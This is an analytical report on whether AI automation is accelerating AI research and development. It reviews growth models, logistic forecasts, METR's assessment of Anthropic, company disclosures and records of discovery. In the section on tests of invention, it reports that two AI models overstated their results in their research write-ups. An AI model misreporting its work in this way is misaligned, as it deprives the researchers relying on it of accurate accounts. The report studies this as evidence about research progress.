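| Exactly 1 | Partly make up for it | r multiplied by labour's share of research spending above 1 |
| Below 1 | Raise research effort only up to a limit | β below 0, so ideas would have to get easier to find |

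If labour accounts for a third of research spending and σ is exactly 1, progress can accelerate on fixed chips only if r is above 3. If σ is below 1, such acceleration is implausible, because it would require ideas to get easier to find, in which case even a human staff of constant size would make accelerating progress. Automation could still bring a one-time speed-up, as in Jones's task model.

Whitfill and Wu used 27 yearly observations across OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They first treated all computing power for research alike and estimated σ at 2.58, which implies that researchers and computing power replace each other easily. They then assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. This gave a σ of −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and implies that researchers cannot replace experiments at all.

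The results differ because they depend on which price is used. A unit of computing power became cheaper relative to staff, and companies spent a rising share of their money on computing power, as one would expect if it could replace staff. But the largest models grew so fast that an experiment close to their size became more expensive relative to staff. If that is the relevant price, companies spent a rising share on something that was getting more expensive, so they probably cannot do without it.

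The data are too weak to decide between the two models. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing power, so they assumed it was always one third of training computing power at every company, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second model, this amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed. Their staff numbers include people who do no research, and they estimated many salaries from sources such as job advertisements.

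Gundlach and colleagues' findings give some support to the second model, since the value of a new method may become clear only at large scale. If that model is right, more efficient algorithms would not relieve the shortage by themselves. They reduce the computing power an experiment needs, but they also make the largest models more capable for the same computing power, so a company testing ideas near the frontier can run no more experiments than before. AI could help by learning more from small experiments. If it could learn as much from an experiment a thousandth of the size, the same chips could run a thousand times as many. But Whitfill and Wu show that a fixed advantage of this kind does not change the condition for acceleration, so AI would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments.

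OpenAI's use of its chips shows how much experiments matter to AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that OpenAI used only 10% of its research and development computing power in 2024 for the final training of released models, and the other 90% for experiments, including training runs that did not lead directly to a product. They report similar proportions at Chinese companies. These proportions are very different from the ratio that Whitfill and Wu assumed. A wrong ratio would not bias Whitfill and Wu's results if it had stayed constant, but the gap shows how little outsiders know about this input.

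The 90% share makes a bottleneck seem more likely, because a company would be unlikely to spend so much on experiments if its researchers could easily do without them. But human researchers may run many experiments that more careful researchers would skip. If AI researchers could skip half of all experiments, the same chips could run twice as many useful ones. That would be a large gain, but they could not keep repeating it, because there would be fewer unnecessary experiments left to cut.

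In a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argued for settling the question by experiment. Cunningham and colleagues describe one such experiment, in which an AI company would randomly vary how much labour and computing power its research teams get and compare their progress. If doubling a team's researchers made its progress 1.5 times as fast, and doubling its chips as well added nothing, computing power would not be the bottleneck. If doubling the researchers had almost no effect until the chips doubled too, acceleration with a fixed supply of chips would look very unlikely.

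Such an experiment would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour instead of human labour, or asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the chips or both. The survey would be cheapest, but managers have no experience of a laboratory with plentiful researchers and scarce chips. An experiment that gave some teams 10 or 100 times as many AI researchers on the same chips would come much closer to the conditions the forecasts are about.

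## How high is the ceiling, and does a new curve follow the old one?

Estimates of r describe how quickly AI research has been getting harder, but r would fall further as software approached its limits, so forecasters also need to know how far away those limits are. They can fit a logistic curve to past progress and see where it levels off, but this rarely works before growth has begun to slow.

### Reading a ceiling from a rising curve

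On a logistic curve, the percentage growth rate is g(1 − N/K), so the ceiling K affects growth very little while N is small. When N is 50, a quantity with a ceiling of 1,000 grows at 95% of its initial rate, and one with a ceiling of 10,000 grows at 99.5%. The table shows both from that point, with g at 100% a year.

| Year | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 10,000 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | none |
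| 1 | 98 | 100 | 2% |
| 2 | 185 | 199 | 7% |
| 3 | 337 | 393 | 17% |
| 4 | 560 | 771 | 38% |
| 5 | 806 | 1,482 | 84% |

If each measurement can be off by 10%, the two series are hard to tell apart for the first two years. The gap is obvious by the fourth year, but by then the lower series is more than halfway to its ceiling. A forecaster also has to estimate g from the same data, and a slightly higher g with a low ceiling produces almost the same early numbers as a slightly lower g with a high ceiling.

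Attaccalite and Barland ran into this problem with physics topics. They could not fit their model accurately to research on graphene, topological insulators, quantum computing and photovoltaics, which was still growing or had only just begun to lose share.

### A logistic forecast for AI

Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, nevertheless fitted logistic curves to the history of AI. Their main data are the cumulative number of notable AI systems from 1950 to 2023, as listed by the website Our World in Data. Because AI has had three periods of enthusiasm with slumps in between, they added three logistic curves together:

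L(t) = a₀ + Σ aᵢ / (1 + e^(−(t − mᵢ)/wᵢ))

L(t) is the number of systems by year t, and a₀ is the starting level. For each wave i, aᵢ is the number of systems it eventually adds, mᵢ is the year it adds them fastest, and wᵢ determines how long the wave lasts.

| Wave | Fastest point | Systems added in the end | Approximate span |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1957 | 15 | 1950–1965 |
| Second | 1993 | 63 | 1967–2020 |
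| Third (deep learning) | 2024 | 1,665 | 2009–2040 |

A second dataset, the cumulative number of AI papers on arXiv from 2008 to 2023, also put the fastest growth around 2024 and the end of the wave in 2036. Jin and colleagues concluded that the present wave would fade between 2035 and 2040 unless researchers made a fundamental breakthrough, and that a technological singularity was unlikely in the foreseeable future. They see large language models as an extension of earlier deep learning, so they do not count them as a fundamental breakthrough.

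Jin and colleagues use the convention that a wave ends when it has produced about 97% of its systems, so the end dates are only as reliable as the fitted ceiling. The third wave's fastest point also falls after the last year of data, so the total had not passed its midpoint when the data ended. The two series in the earlier example are hardest to tell apart before the midpoint.

The estimated ceiling depends on whether the systems are fitted together or in groups. Jin and colleagues also fitted separate curves to systems from universities, from companies and from collaborations between the two. For 2023, these three curves add up to about 770 systems, almost exactly the number on the curve for all systems. But their ceilings add up to about 1,255, while the ceiling for all systems is about 1,740. The same data therefore give either about 490 or about 970 notable systems still to come after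 2023, depending on the fit.

The comparison with other models is also less decisive than Jin and colleagues suggest, because a curve that levels off and a curve that speeds up describe the record about equally well. Their three waves, which level off, had an average error of 3%, compared with 35% for a single exponential, and they treat this as a strong refutation of exponential growth. But they also tested the log-periodic power law, a formula from research on financial bubbles in which growth accelerates towards a critical date. It scored 168.9 and the three waves scored 168.6 on a measure that balances closeness of fit against the number of parameters.

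Jin and colleagues also looked for limits outside AI research by fitting logistic curves to the number of internet users and the average number of transistors in new graphics chips. They expect both to approach saturation after 2035. The number of internet users has to level off once nearly everyone is online, but those users can go on producing text. Companies can buy more chips when new chips stop improving. The curves make shortages of data and computing power more plausible, but don't show when those shortages would stop progress.

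### Counting systems and measuring capability

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks into one score, shows no slowdown after 2024. Epoch AI fitted straight lines through the models that set a new record when they came out. The record rose by 6 points a year before OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, and by 14 points a year afterwards. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI, which used data going back to December 2021, placed the speed-up in April 2024 and found rates of about 8 points a year before it and 15 after.

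The line for reasoning models, fitted to releases up to June 2026, projects a record of 168 for mid-November, with a 90% range of roughly 164 to 174. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. That score is about five months ahead of the trend and at the top of the range. The previous record of 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, was also ahead of the line, which does not reach 169 until December. Bogaart and colleagues caution that Fable 5.2's score is only one data point.

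This result is compatible with the logistic fit because Jin and colleagues counted systems and papers, which indicate activity, while the index tracks how capable the best model is. If leading models became so expensive that only a few companies could train them, the number of new systems per year could fall while each one improved on the last by more than before. So the forecast could be right about the number of systems but a poor guide to capability.

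Even if capability did follow the same curve, November 2026 would be too early to notice a slowdown. On the fitted curve for the third wave, the yearly increase would be only 7% below its peak by then, and about a third below it in 2030. The index has so far moved in the opposite direction, which counts against applying the curve to capability, but a few more years of scores would be a much better test.

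The index also has weaknesses as a record of progress. Its scale is arbitrary, according to Globaia, a website that charts the scores. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places other models relative to them, so a straight line on this scale could curve upward or flatten on another. Past scores can also shift by a few points when Epoch AI recalculates.

Epoch AI also changed its statistical method in the autumn of 2026. The change moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average. But Tim H (2026) points out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that when a model answers everything on a benchmark correctly, the benchmark cannot show how much better the model could have done, so the model's place on the scale depends partly on how Epoch AI treats perfect scores. This problem is likely to matter most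 for the best models.

A high score on the index does not mean a model can do a whole job, either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

### When a new curve begins

Jin and colleagues made their forecast conditional on no new breakthrough, and growth has often resumed after a field seemed to be levelling off. Price predicted a ceiling for science as a whole, but he did not think a ceiling always ended growth. In *Little Science, Big Science*, he wrote that growth can swing up and down near a ceiling, or a new logistic curve can start from the top of the old one. In one of his examples, the discovery of chemical elements slowed as chemists exhausted one method of finding them, then picked up when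 a new method became available.

Something similar happened in research on superconductivity, the ability of some materials to carry current without resistance. An established community was already studying it when physicists discovered materials that superconduct at much higher temperatures. The subject's share of physics papers then shot up, which no curve fitted to earlier papers could have predicted, and it became the largest of the 28 topics in Attaccalite and Barland's study. They could not describe research on it with the single rise and fall they fitted to other topics.

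One discovery started a second curve, but that curve also flattened. After its peak in the late 1980s, the share fell by about 4.5% a year, about as fast as physics grew, so the number of papers on superconductivity probably stayed roughly level.

Much of the present, third wave of AI builds on ideas from the second. Researchers developed backpropagation (the standard way of training neural networks), convolutional networks for images and the LSTM during the second wave, and these became the foundation of deep learning decades later. In the fit by Jin and colleagues, the third wave begins around 2009, while the second is still running, so a new wave can start before the old one has visibly ended.

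A field that looks exhausted may contain good ideas that do not work yet, which automated researchers could retest with little effort whenever computing power or data improved. The waits between waves have also been long. The fastest points of the three waves are 36 and 31 years apart, though two intervals are far too few to predict the next. If automation shortened the search for new approaches as much as it shortened work within an existing approach, one curve could follow another with little pause. If it helped only with the existing approach, AI would reach the top of the present curve sooner, but the wait for the next might be just as long.

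The size of each new curve matters as much as its timing. The three waves of AI added about 15, 63 and 1,665 notable systems, whereas Chollet assumed that each paradigm shift would matter less than the last. These are counts of systems, not ideas, and the last number is an uncertain projection. But by 2023 AI had already produced about ten times as many notable systems as the first two waves together, so the record doesn't support the idea that its waves are shrinking.

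### Picking apples

Automated research could also produce a series of small curves within a single wave. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach the whole tree but pick slowly. An AI model picks quickly and cheaply but reaches only the lower branches. It soon clears them, and running it longer achieves very little.

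The share of apples left on the tree is

h·e^(−ax − by) + (1 − h)·e^(−ax)

Here h is the share of apples the AI can reach, x and y are the amounts spent on people and AI, and a and b are the rates at which people and AI find apples per dollar. The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only people can pick.

Suppose the AI can reach 40% of the apples and finds them ten times as fast per dollar as people do.

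| Budget | Picked by AI alone | Picked by people alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 25% | 10% |
| $5 million | 40% | 39% |
| $10 million | 40% | 63% |
| $20 million | 40% | 86% |

With these numbers, a company should spend its first $1.8 million on AI, which would pick a third of all the apples. The remaining low apples would then be so sparse that another dollar would achieve more if spent on people. The company would go back to human research until a model with a longer reach came out, when progress would jump and then stall again.

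The apple-picking model differs from the growth models behind most forecasts of acceleration. In Eth and Davidson's model, AI already matches human researchers, so cheaper AI means more AI researchers and faster progress. In the apple-picking model, extra copies of the same AI soon run out of improvements they can find. A single number such as A also can't describe the state of a technology in this model. Two trees with the same number of apples left can offer an AI very different prospects, because one may have lost its low apples and the other its high ones.

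Cunningham and Shetty's evidence includes a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Between May 2024 and early 2026, 77 successive records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. One human invention, a training method called Muon, reduced the time by 21%. Among the contributions from AI systems, one saved about 1.2% by using faster library code, and another saved about 0.9% by combining two operations. Cunningham and Shetty loosely estimated that AI agents in March 2026 could contribute the equivalent of a week to a month of professional work on a well-studied problem before they stalled. A second run of the same agent would add less than the first.

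Those figures describe outdated AI models. The record on Epoch AI's index rose by about 15 points between March and November 2026, roughly a year of progress at the recent trend. If the apple-picking model is right, the newer AI models should find improvements that the older ones missed, then stall at a higher level. Repeating the same test with each generation would show whether they do.

The index has risen steadily, but this could happen even if every model brings a jump in progress and then stalls. Companies release models often and keep improving the software around them, human discoveries open up new improvements for AI to find, and AI helps people with their own research.

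The apple-picking model also allows for self-sustaining acceleration, because the improvements each AI finds can extend the next one's reach. Suppose each extra 1% of the apples adds 1.5 centimetres to the next AI's reach. If an AI that is 10 centimetres taller than the last finds another 8% of the apples, its successor will be another 12 centimetres taller, and the gains will grow. If it finds only another 5%, its successor will gain 7.5 centimetres, and the gains will shrink. Acceleration therefore requires enough improvements just above the AI's current reach. It could start in a dense part of the tree and stop at a gap, even with many apples still higher up.

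Cunningham and Shetty expect the density of improvements to vary between kinds of AI research. Better prompts are easy to test, so AI may find many improvements there. Pretraining is harder, because finding out whether a change works at scale takes a long and expensive run. The model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, so progress could stall sooner than it implies. But it does not cap progress at human ability, since an AI that surpassed people could find improvements that they never would.

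### The distance to the limits

Software would still face a physical limit even if new approaches kept arriving. The human brain gives a rough idea of how much software could improve. If a brain can learn a job with a thousandth of the computing power that AI needs, then software a thousand times as efficient should be possible. The comparison is uncertain because it requires converting the activity of brain cells into computer operations.

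Software might become more efficient than the brain, since evolution had to build the brain from living cells and had no reason to make it the best possible learner. Forecasters have asked experts how this could happen and how large each gain could be, with some allowance for fundamental improvements. The answers are educated guesses, and the total possible gain could lie well outside the range they suggest.

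How much that distance matters depends on r. The table uses the earlier example of AI research on fixed chips, in which the first doubling of efficiency takes a year. It compares a limit a thousand times above the starting point, about ten doublings away, with one a billion times above it, about thirty doublings away. It leaves out the extra difficulty of the last improvements before the limit.

| r | Time to a thousandfold gain | Time to a billionfold gain |
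|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 7.5 years | 13 years |
| 0.75 | 20 years | 424 years |

If r is 0.75, the higher limit hardly matters to anyone alive today, because diminishing returns slow progress long before software gets near it. If r is 1.2, the last twenty doublings take less than six years, so the height of the limit determines how far the acceleration goes. A low limit could matter soon even without acceleration. If efficiency kept tripling every year, the rate Ho and colleagues estimated for pretraining, software would improve a thousandfold in a little over six years.

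## Has automation sped up AI development so far?

Some of the feedback that forecasters debate may already have begun, but it is hard for outsiders to observe because companies keep their strongest models and most of their research data private. In 2026, however, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclosed some of their own measurements, and Anthropic let METR examine its internal data.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

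A small METR team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, reviewing benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, and interviewing about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

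The main measurement comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4 times. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models.

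Mowshowitz (2026) acknowledges in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's released models alone would also fit a single jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. The apple-picking model would predict this pattern. Adding unreleased models makes this interpretation harder to defend and raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It had no comparable company without AI help to study, so it guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. If that guess is right, Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training,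 although Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life".

Readers cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, saying that publishing it could accelerate other developers. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) highlights METR's statement that it found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. That finding matters a great deal to the dispute over automated research, but the public cannot verify it.

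Anthropic was more cautious in its own statements. In August it told the public that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic said in a securities filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

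The assessment is the best evidence so far that AI has sped up research at a leading company, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Anthropic's benchmarks are also running out of difficult questions, and progress on well-specified tasks may not carry over to work with vaguer goals. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues also warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

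### Reports from OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often the company's agents completed tasks from its researchers without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in November. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). But the mix of tasks also changed, so the rates may have risen simply because researchers got better at choosing what to delegate.

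The average combines tasks with very different results. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of the training-run checks they were given but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models. By Amdahl's law, the inference coding would limit the overall speedup of any project that needs both kinds of work.

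Companies also publish figures for activity, which probably exaggerate the effect on progress. An earlier OpenAI report from September, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), found that agents did 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that the company also had much more computing power, and that the overall pace of progress would probably rise less than such measures. At Anthropic, the code each engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, according to a company report cited by Cunningham and colleagues. That is far more than the twofold speed-up METR later estimated.

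OpenAI's task data also cast doubt on forecasts that rely on METR's time horizons. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used benchmark scores to predict how long a task agents could complete with 80% success at OpenAI and Google, then compared the predictions with the companies' internal results. The prediction was 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times too high for Google. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or almost two years of progress at the rate METR has measured since 2023. Tadepalli's model relies on METR's time horizons, so it may greatly overestimate what agents do in practice. Naam also found that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. But if researchers give agents harder tasks as models improve, the internal figures will understate the improvement.

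Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate even though AI wrote most of the company's production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company credited to more computing power and organisational investment.

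A few weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at Google DeepMind, nevertheless called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, in an interview covered by The News International (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, November 2026). The two statements can both be true, because if ideas are getting harder to find, AI may do a growing share of the work just to keep progress steady. Kavukcuoglu may also have meant the term broadly, as Ord does. The index is better evidence than the interview of whether progress has sped up.

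### Tests of invention

Most of the work described in these reports was carrying out ideas that people chose. OpenAI's agents devoted very little of their output to high-level planning, and researchers interviewed for the November report still criticised the agents' research judgment. The researchers said the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra came from people, but that OpenAI's coding agent had helped generate key insights about pretraining for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

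In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI directly tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. Both ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They already knew of the human method, so their results are little evidence that they can invent one.

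In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. One training method and two research questions are a very small sample, and stronger models have come out since. Still, both tests suggest that AI was better at carrying out research than at deciding what would make it succeed.

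Cunningham and colleagues cite a more favourable result from an Anthropic study, in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the company's 2025 models. But choosing the better next step in an existing project is easier than inventing a new method, so AI could improve quickly at making such choices while remaining weak at invention.

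### The calibration of 15% against 9%

Even a large contribution from AI need not be enough to make progress accelerate by itself. In September, before METR published its assessment, Cunningham and colleagues compared the feedback from AI to AI research with the strength it would need. They multiplied three quantities:

- the returns to research effort, r, which they set at 1
- the effect of better algorithms on a model's index score, which they put at 6.5, meaning that a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points
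- the percentage by which research effort rises with each extra index point, for which they had almost no direct evidence

Acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1. The third quantity therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point has to raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

To see why, suppose algorithms become 1% more efficient, which adds 0.065 points. If each point makes research 15% more productive, this gain makes research about 1% more productive. When r is 1, that just offsets the next improvement being harder to find, so the growth rate stays constant. If each point raised productivity by more than 15%, the growth rate would rise.

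Cunningham and colleagues compared this threshold with recent experience. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher, and Anthropic staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. If each point raised productivity by the same percentage, that percentage was about 9% (1.09^16 is roughly 4). At that rate, a 1% gain in efficiency leads to only about 0.6% more research, so the loop on its own would fade.

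The fourfold figure is probably too high. It describes engineers' labour, which is only one part of research, and people find it hard to estimate their own productivity. METR (2026) made a similar objection to a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report, and also criticised the survey's sample size and framing. OpenAI's staff valued AI less when asked a different question. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team for three months of access to the best agents. If a team's output is proportional to its size, the agents would have to make the remaining people about 1.7 times as productive to make up for the loss. Spread over 16 points, that is a gain of only about 3% per point.

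But an average over 16 points can hide a recent increase. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and again over the last four, the average gain would still be 9% per point, but the gain over the last four would be 19% per point, well above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is rising, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The threshold is uncertain too. Estimates of r range from well below 1 to above 2. If r were 0.5, each point would have to raise productivity by about 31%, but if r were 2, 8% would be enough, which the estimated 9% already exceeds. The figure of 6.5 points is based on how computing power affects index scores, and assumes that better algorithms have the same effect. If many algorithmic gains depend on larger training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found, algorithms would add fewer points with a fixed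 stock of chips. If they added 4 points instead of 6.5, the threshold would be 25%.

Cunningham and colleagues also suggest estimating the missing quantity from research budgets. Older data imply that one extra index point helps research about as much as 15% to 30% more computing power for running AI researchers. Multiplying that percentage by the share of the research budget spent on running them gives the effect on total research effort. To reach the 15% threshold, that share would have to be about half the budget at the 30% estimate, and all of it at the 15% estimate. Nobody outside the companies knows the share, but Cunningham and colleagues think the companies still spend little on running AI researchers compared with staff and experiments.

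### What METR's finding adds

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses METR's estimate to work backwards from faster progress to how much AI must be helping. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Overall progress comes from better software and more training compute. If each used to contribute half and only software sped up, software progress would have to triple for the total to double. Cotra allows for software progress two to three times as fast as before. Software progress depends on both labour and experiments. If they matter equally, doubling software progress without more experiments takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times as much labour because several months of faster progress have already used up easier improvements.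 Anthropic staff informally report a similar gain of about twelve times, although these reports have the same weaknesses as the earlier surveys.

If labour and experiments are equally important, as in the calibration, a tenfold gain in labour multiplies total research effort by only about 3.2, the square root of 10. Over 16 index points, that would be about 7% per point, less than half the threshold. Anthropic's latest internal models are probably more than 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which would make the average lower still. So METR's finding that AI has roughly doubled the pace is compatible with a loop too weak to sustain itself. That finding would point to a self-sustaining loop if most of the gain had come in the last seven points or so.

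A doubling also fits the view that the speed-up will be large but limited. In Jones's task model, research becomes 2.5 times as fast if AI takes over a quarter of human tasks and machines become ten times as productive. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. That figure is only loosely comparable to the quarter in Jones's model, because people still supervised the work and the estimate relied partly on Claude's own ratings. But the comparison shows that AI could double the pace of research without any feedback from one generation of AI to the next.

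### A faster pace and a rising pace

Faster research also uses up the available improvements sooner, so AI's contribution has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Suppose algorithmic efficiency and research effort both tripled every year until AI doubled the growth rate of efficiency, which now grows ninefold a year. If r is 1, research effort must also grow ninefold a year to sustain this. New staff and chips provide only a threefold increase, so AI has to provide another threefold increase every year. If AI's help jumped once and then stopped growing, progress would gradually slow to the old rate. For the pace to keep rising, AI's contribution would have to grow even faster.

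OpenAI researchers' use of AI is growing very fast. The median researcher there used more than $600 worth a day in mid-August and $2,400 in October, at list prices. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* found a similar trend. But another year of monthly doublings would bring the figure to almost $10 million a day per researcher, so growth must slow soon unless AI becomes much cheaper. Part of the current growth may be a one-time effect of companies catching up with what their models can already do.

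In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) sees METR's assessment as strong evidence that full automation will come sooner than he expected, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating with a fixed stock of chips. After reading it, he was much more confident that better models add research labour, but only slightly more confident that extra labour speeds up research without more computing power and that extra research produces better models.

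On the second link, Davidson argues that a doubling rules out the view that computing power already limits research so tightly that extra labour hardly helps. METR's finding counts against that view, but METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, not in computing power for experiments. A shortage of experiments could also start to matter later, once labour is far more plentiful.

Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR's two growth rates, from before and after October 2025, are not enough to show compounding. A third rate, measured over the following year, would show whether progress was still speeding up. Even if it was, that would not prove that the loop could sustain itself, because the companies are still adding chips. The evidence would be stronger if progress kept speeding up after the growth in chips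 had slowed.

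## Where AI has sped up discovery and where it has not

Public records of discoveries are easier to check than measurements from inside AI companies. In August 2026, METR gathered such records from software security, mathematics and algorithm design, and looked for a change of pace around January 2026, when AI's effects might have begun to show. Reports of software vulnerabilities had risen sharply. Mathematics had probably sped up, though METR found this hard to measure. Seven data series on algorithms showed no clear change. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR warned that mistakes probably remained.

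### Software vulnerabilities

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use to break into a system or disrupt it. The table compares reports for all of 2025 with reports for part of 2026.

| Software | 2025 | 2026 | Yearly rate compared with 2025 | Share linked to AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL (encryption) | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times | 46% |
| cURL (data transfer) | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times | 42% |
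| Firefox (web browser) | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times | 11% |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times | 1% |

The last column probably understates AI's role, because people who find flaws do not have to say how they found them. Microsoft wrote in July that AI was helping defenders discover more problems. But fear of AI-assisted attacks may also have made people search harder, which would raise the counts even where AI found little.

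Serious flaws generally increased less than minor ones. In the first half of 2026, the security company VulnCheck recorded 45% more vulnerabilities than in the previous six months, but only 10% more that attackers had used. That gap could narrow, since attacks often come months or years after a report. cURL was an exception, with 14 flaws rated above low severity by late June, compared with 2 in all of 2025.

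The surge may not last, because each flaw can be found only once. If AI finds most of the flaws it can recognise in an old program, reports should fall until a stronger model comes out or programmers add new flaws, much as in the apple-picking model. The number of reports would then rise and fall, like the counts in the publication record, even though AI was as good at finding flaws as before.

### Algorithms up to August

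Most of METR's algorithm series track how fast or how well a program performs. The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 Elo points a year since 2013, and that rate has not increased. The only change for which a language model is credited made the program 0.6% faster. Gurobi, a commercial program for optimisation problems, became 13.1% faster in its 2024 release and 0.6% faster in 2025. Cunningham and Shetty studied a competition to train a small language model. METR counted five AI contributions to that competition, which accounted for little of the overall progress. An AI system set a record in a similar competition for image recognition by cutting the 2.59-second training time by about 23%, but that improvement was not unusually large compared with earlier ones.

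This surprised METR, because researchers had reported AI improving the best known results on one optimisation problem after another. For some of the series, though, the lack of change is weak evidence. The record in a contest to compress a sample of Wikipedia has not moved since October 2023, and Gurobi publishes only one speed comparison a year, so neither could show much about a few months of AI progress. The data also stop in August, before the autumn's results, and the matrix multiplication series has changed dramatically since then.

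### The matrix-multiplication exponent

The schoolbook method of multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n³ steps, so doubling n multiplies the work by about 8. With the method Volker Strassen discovered in 1969, doubling n multiplies the work by about 7. The matrix-multiplication exponent, ω, is the lowest power of n that any method can approach.

| Date | Best known exponent | Source of the improvement |
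|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 2.8074 | Strassen's method |
| 1990 | 2.3755 | Laser method |
| 2010 | 2.3737 | Laser method |
| 2024 | 2.371339 | Laser method |
| August 2026 | 2.371177 | Laser method, with help from AI |
| 24 September 2026 | below 2.258 | New approach by an AI model |
| 2 October 2026 | 2.25 | New approach by an AI model |
| 24 November 2026 | 2.25 | AI proof that no method can do better |

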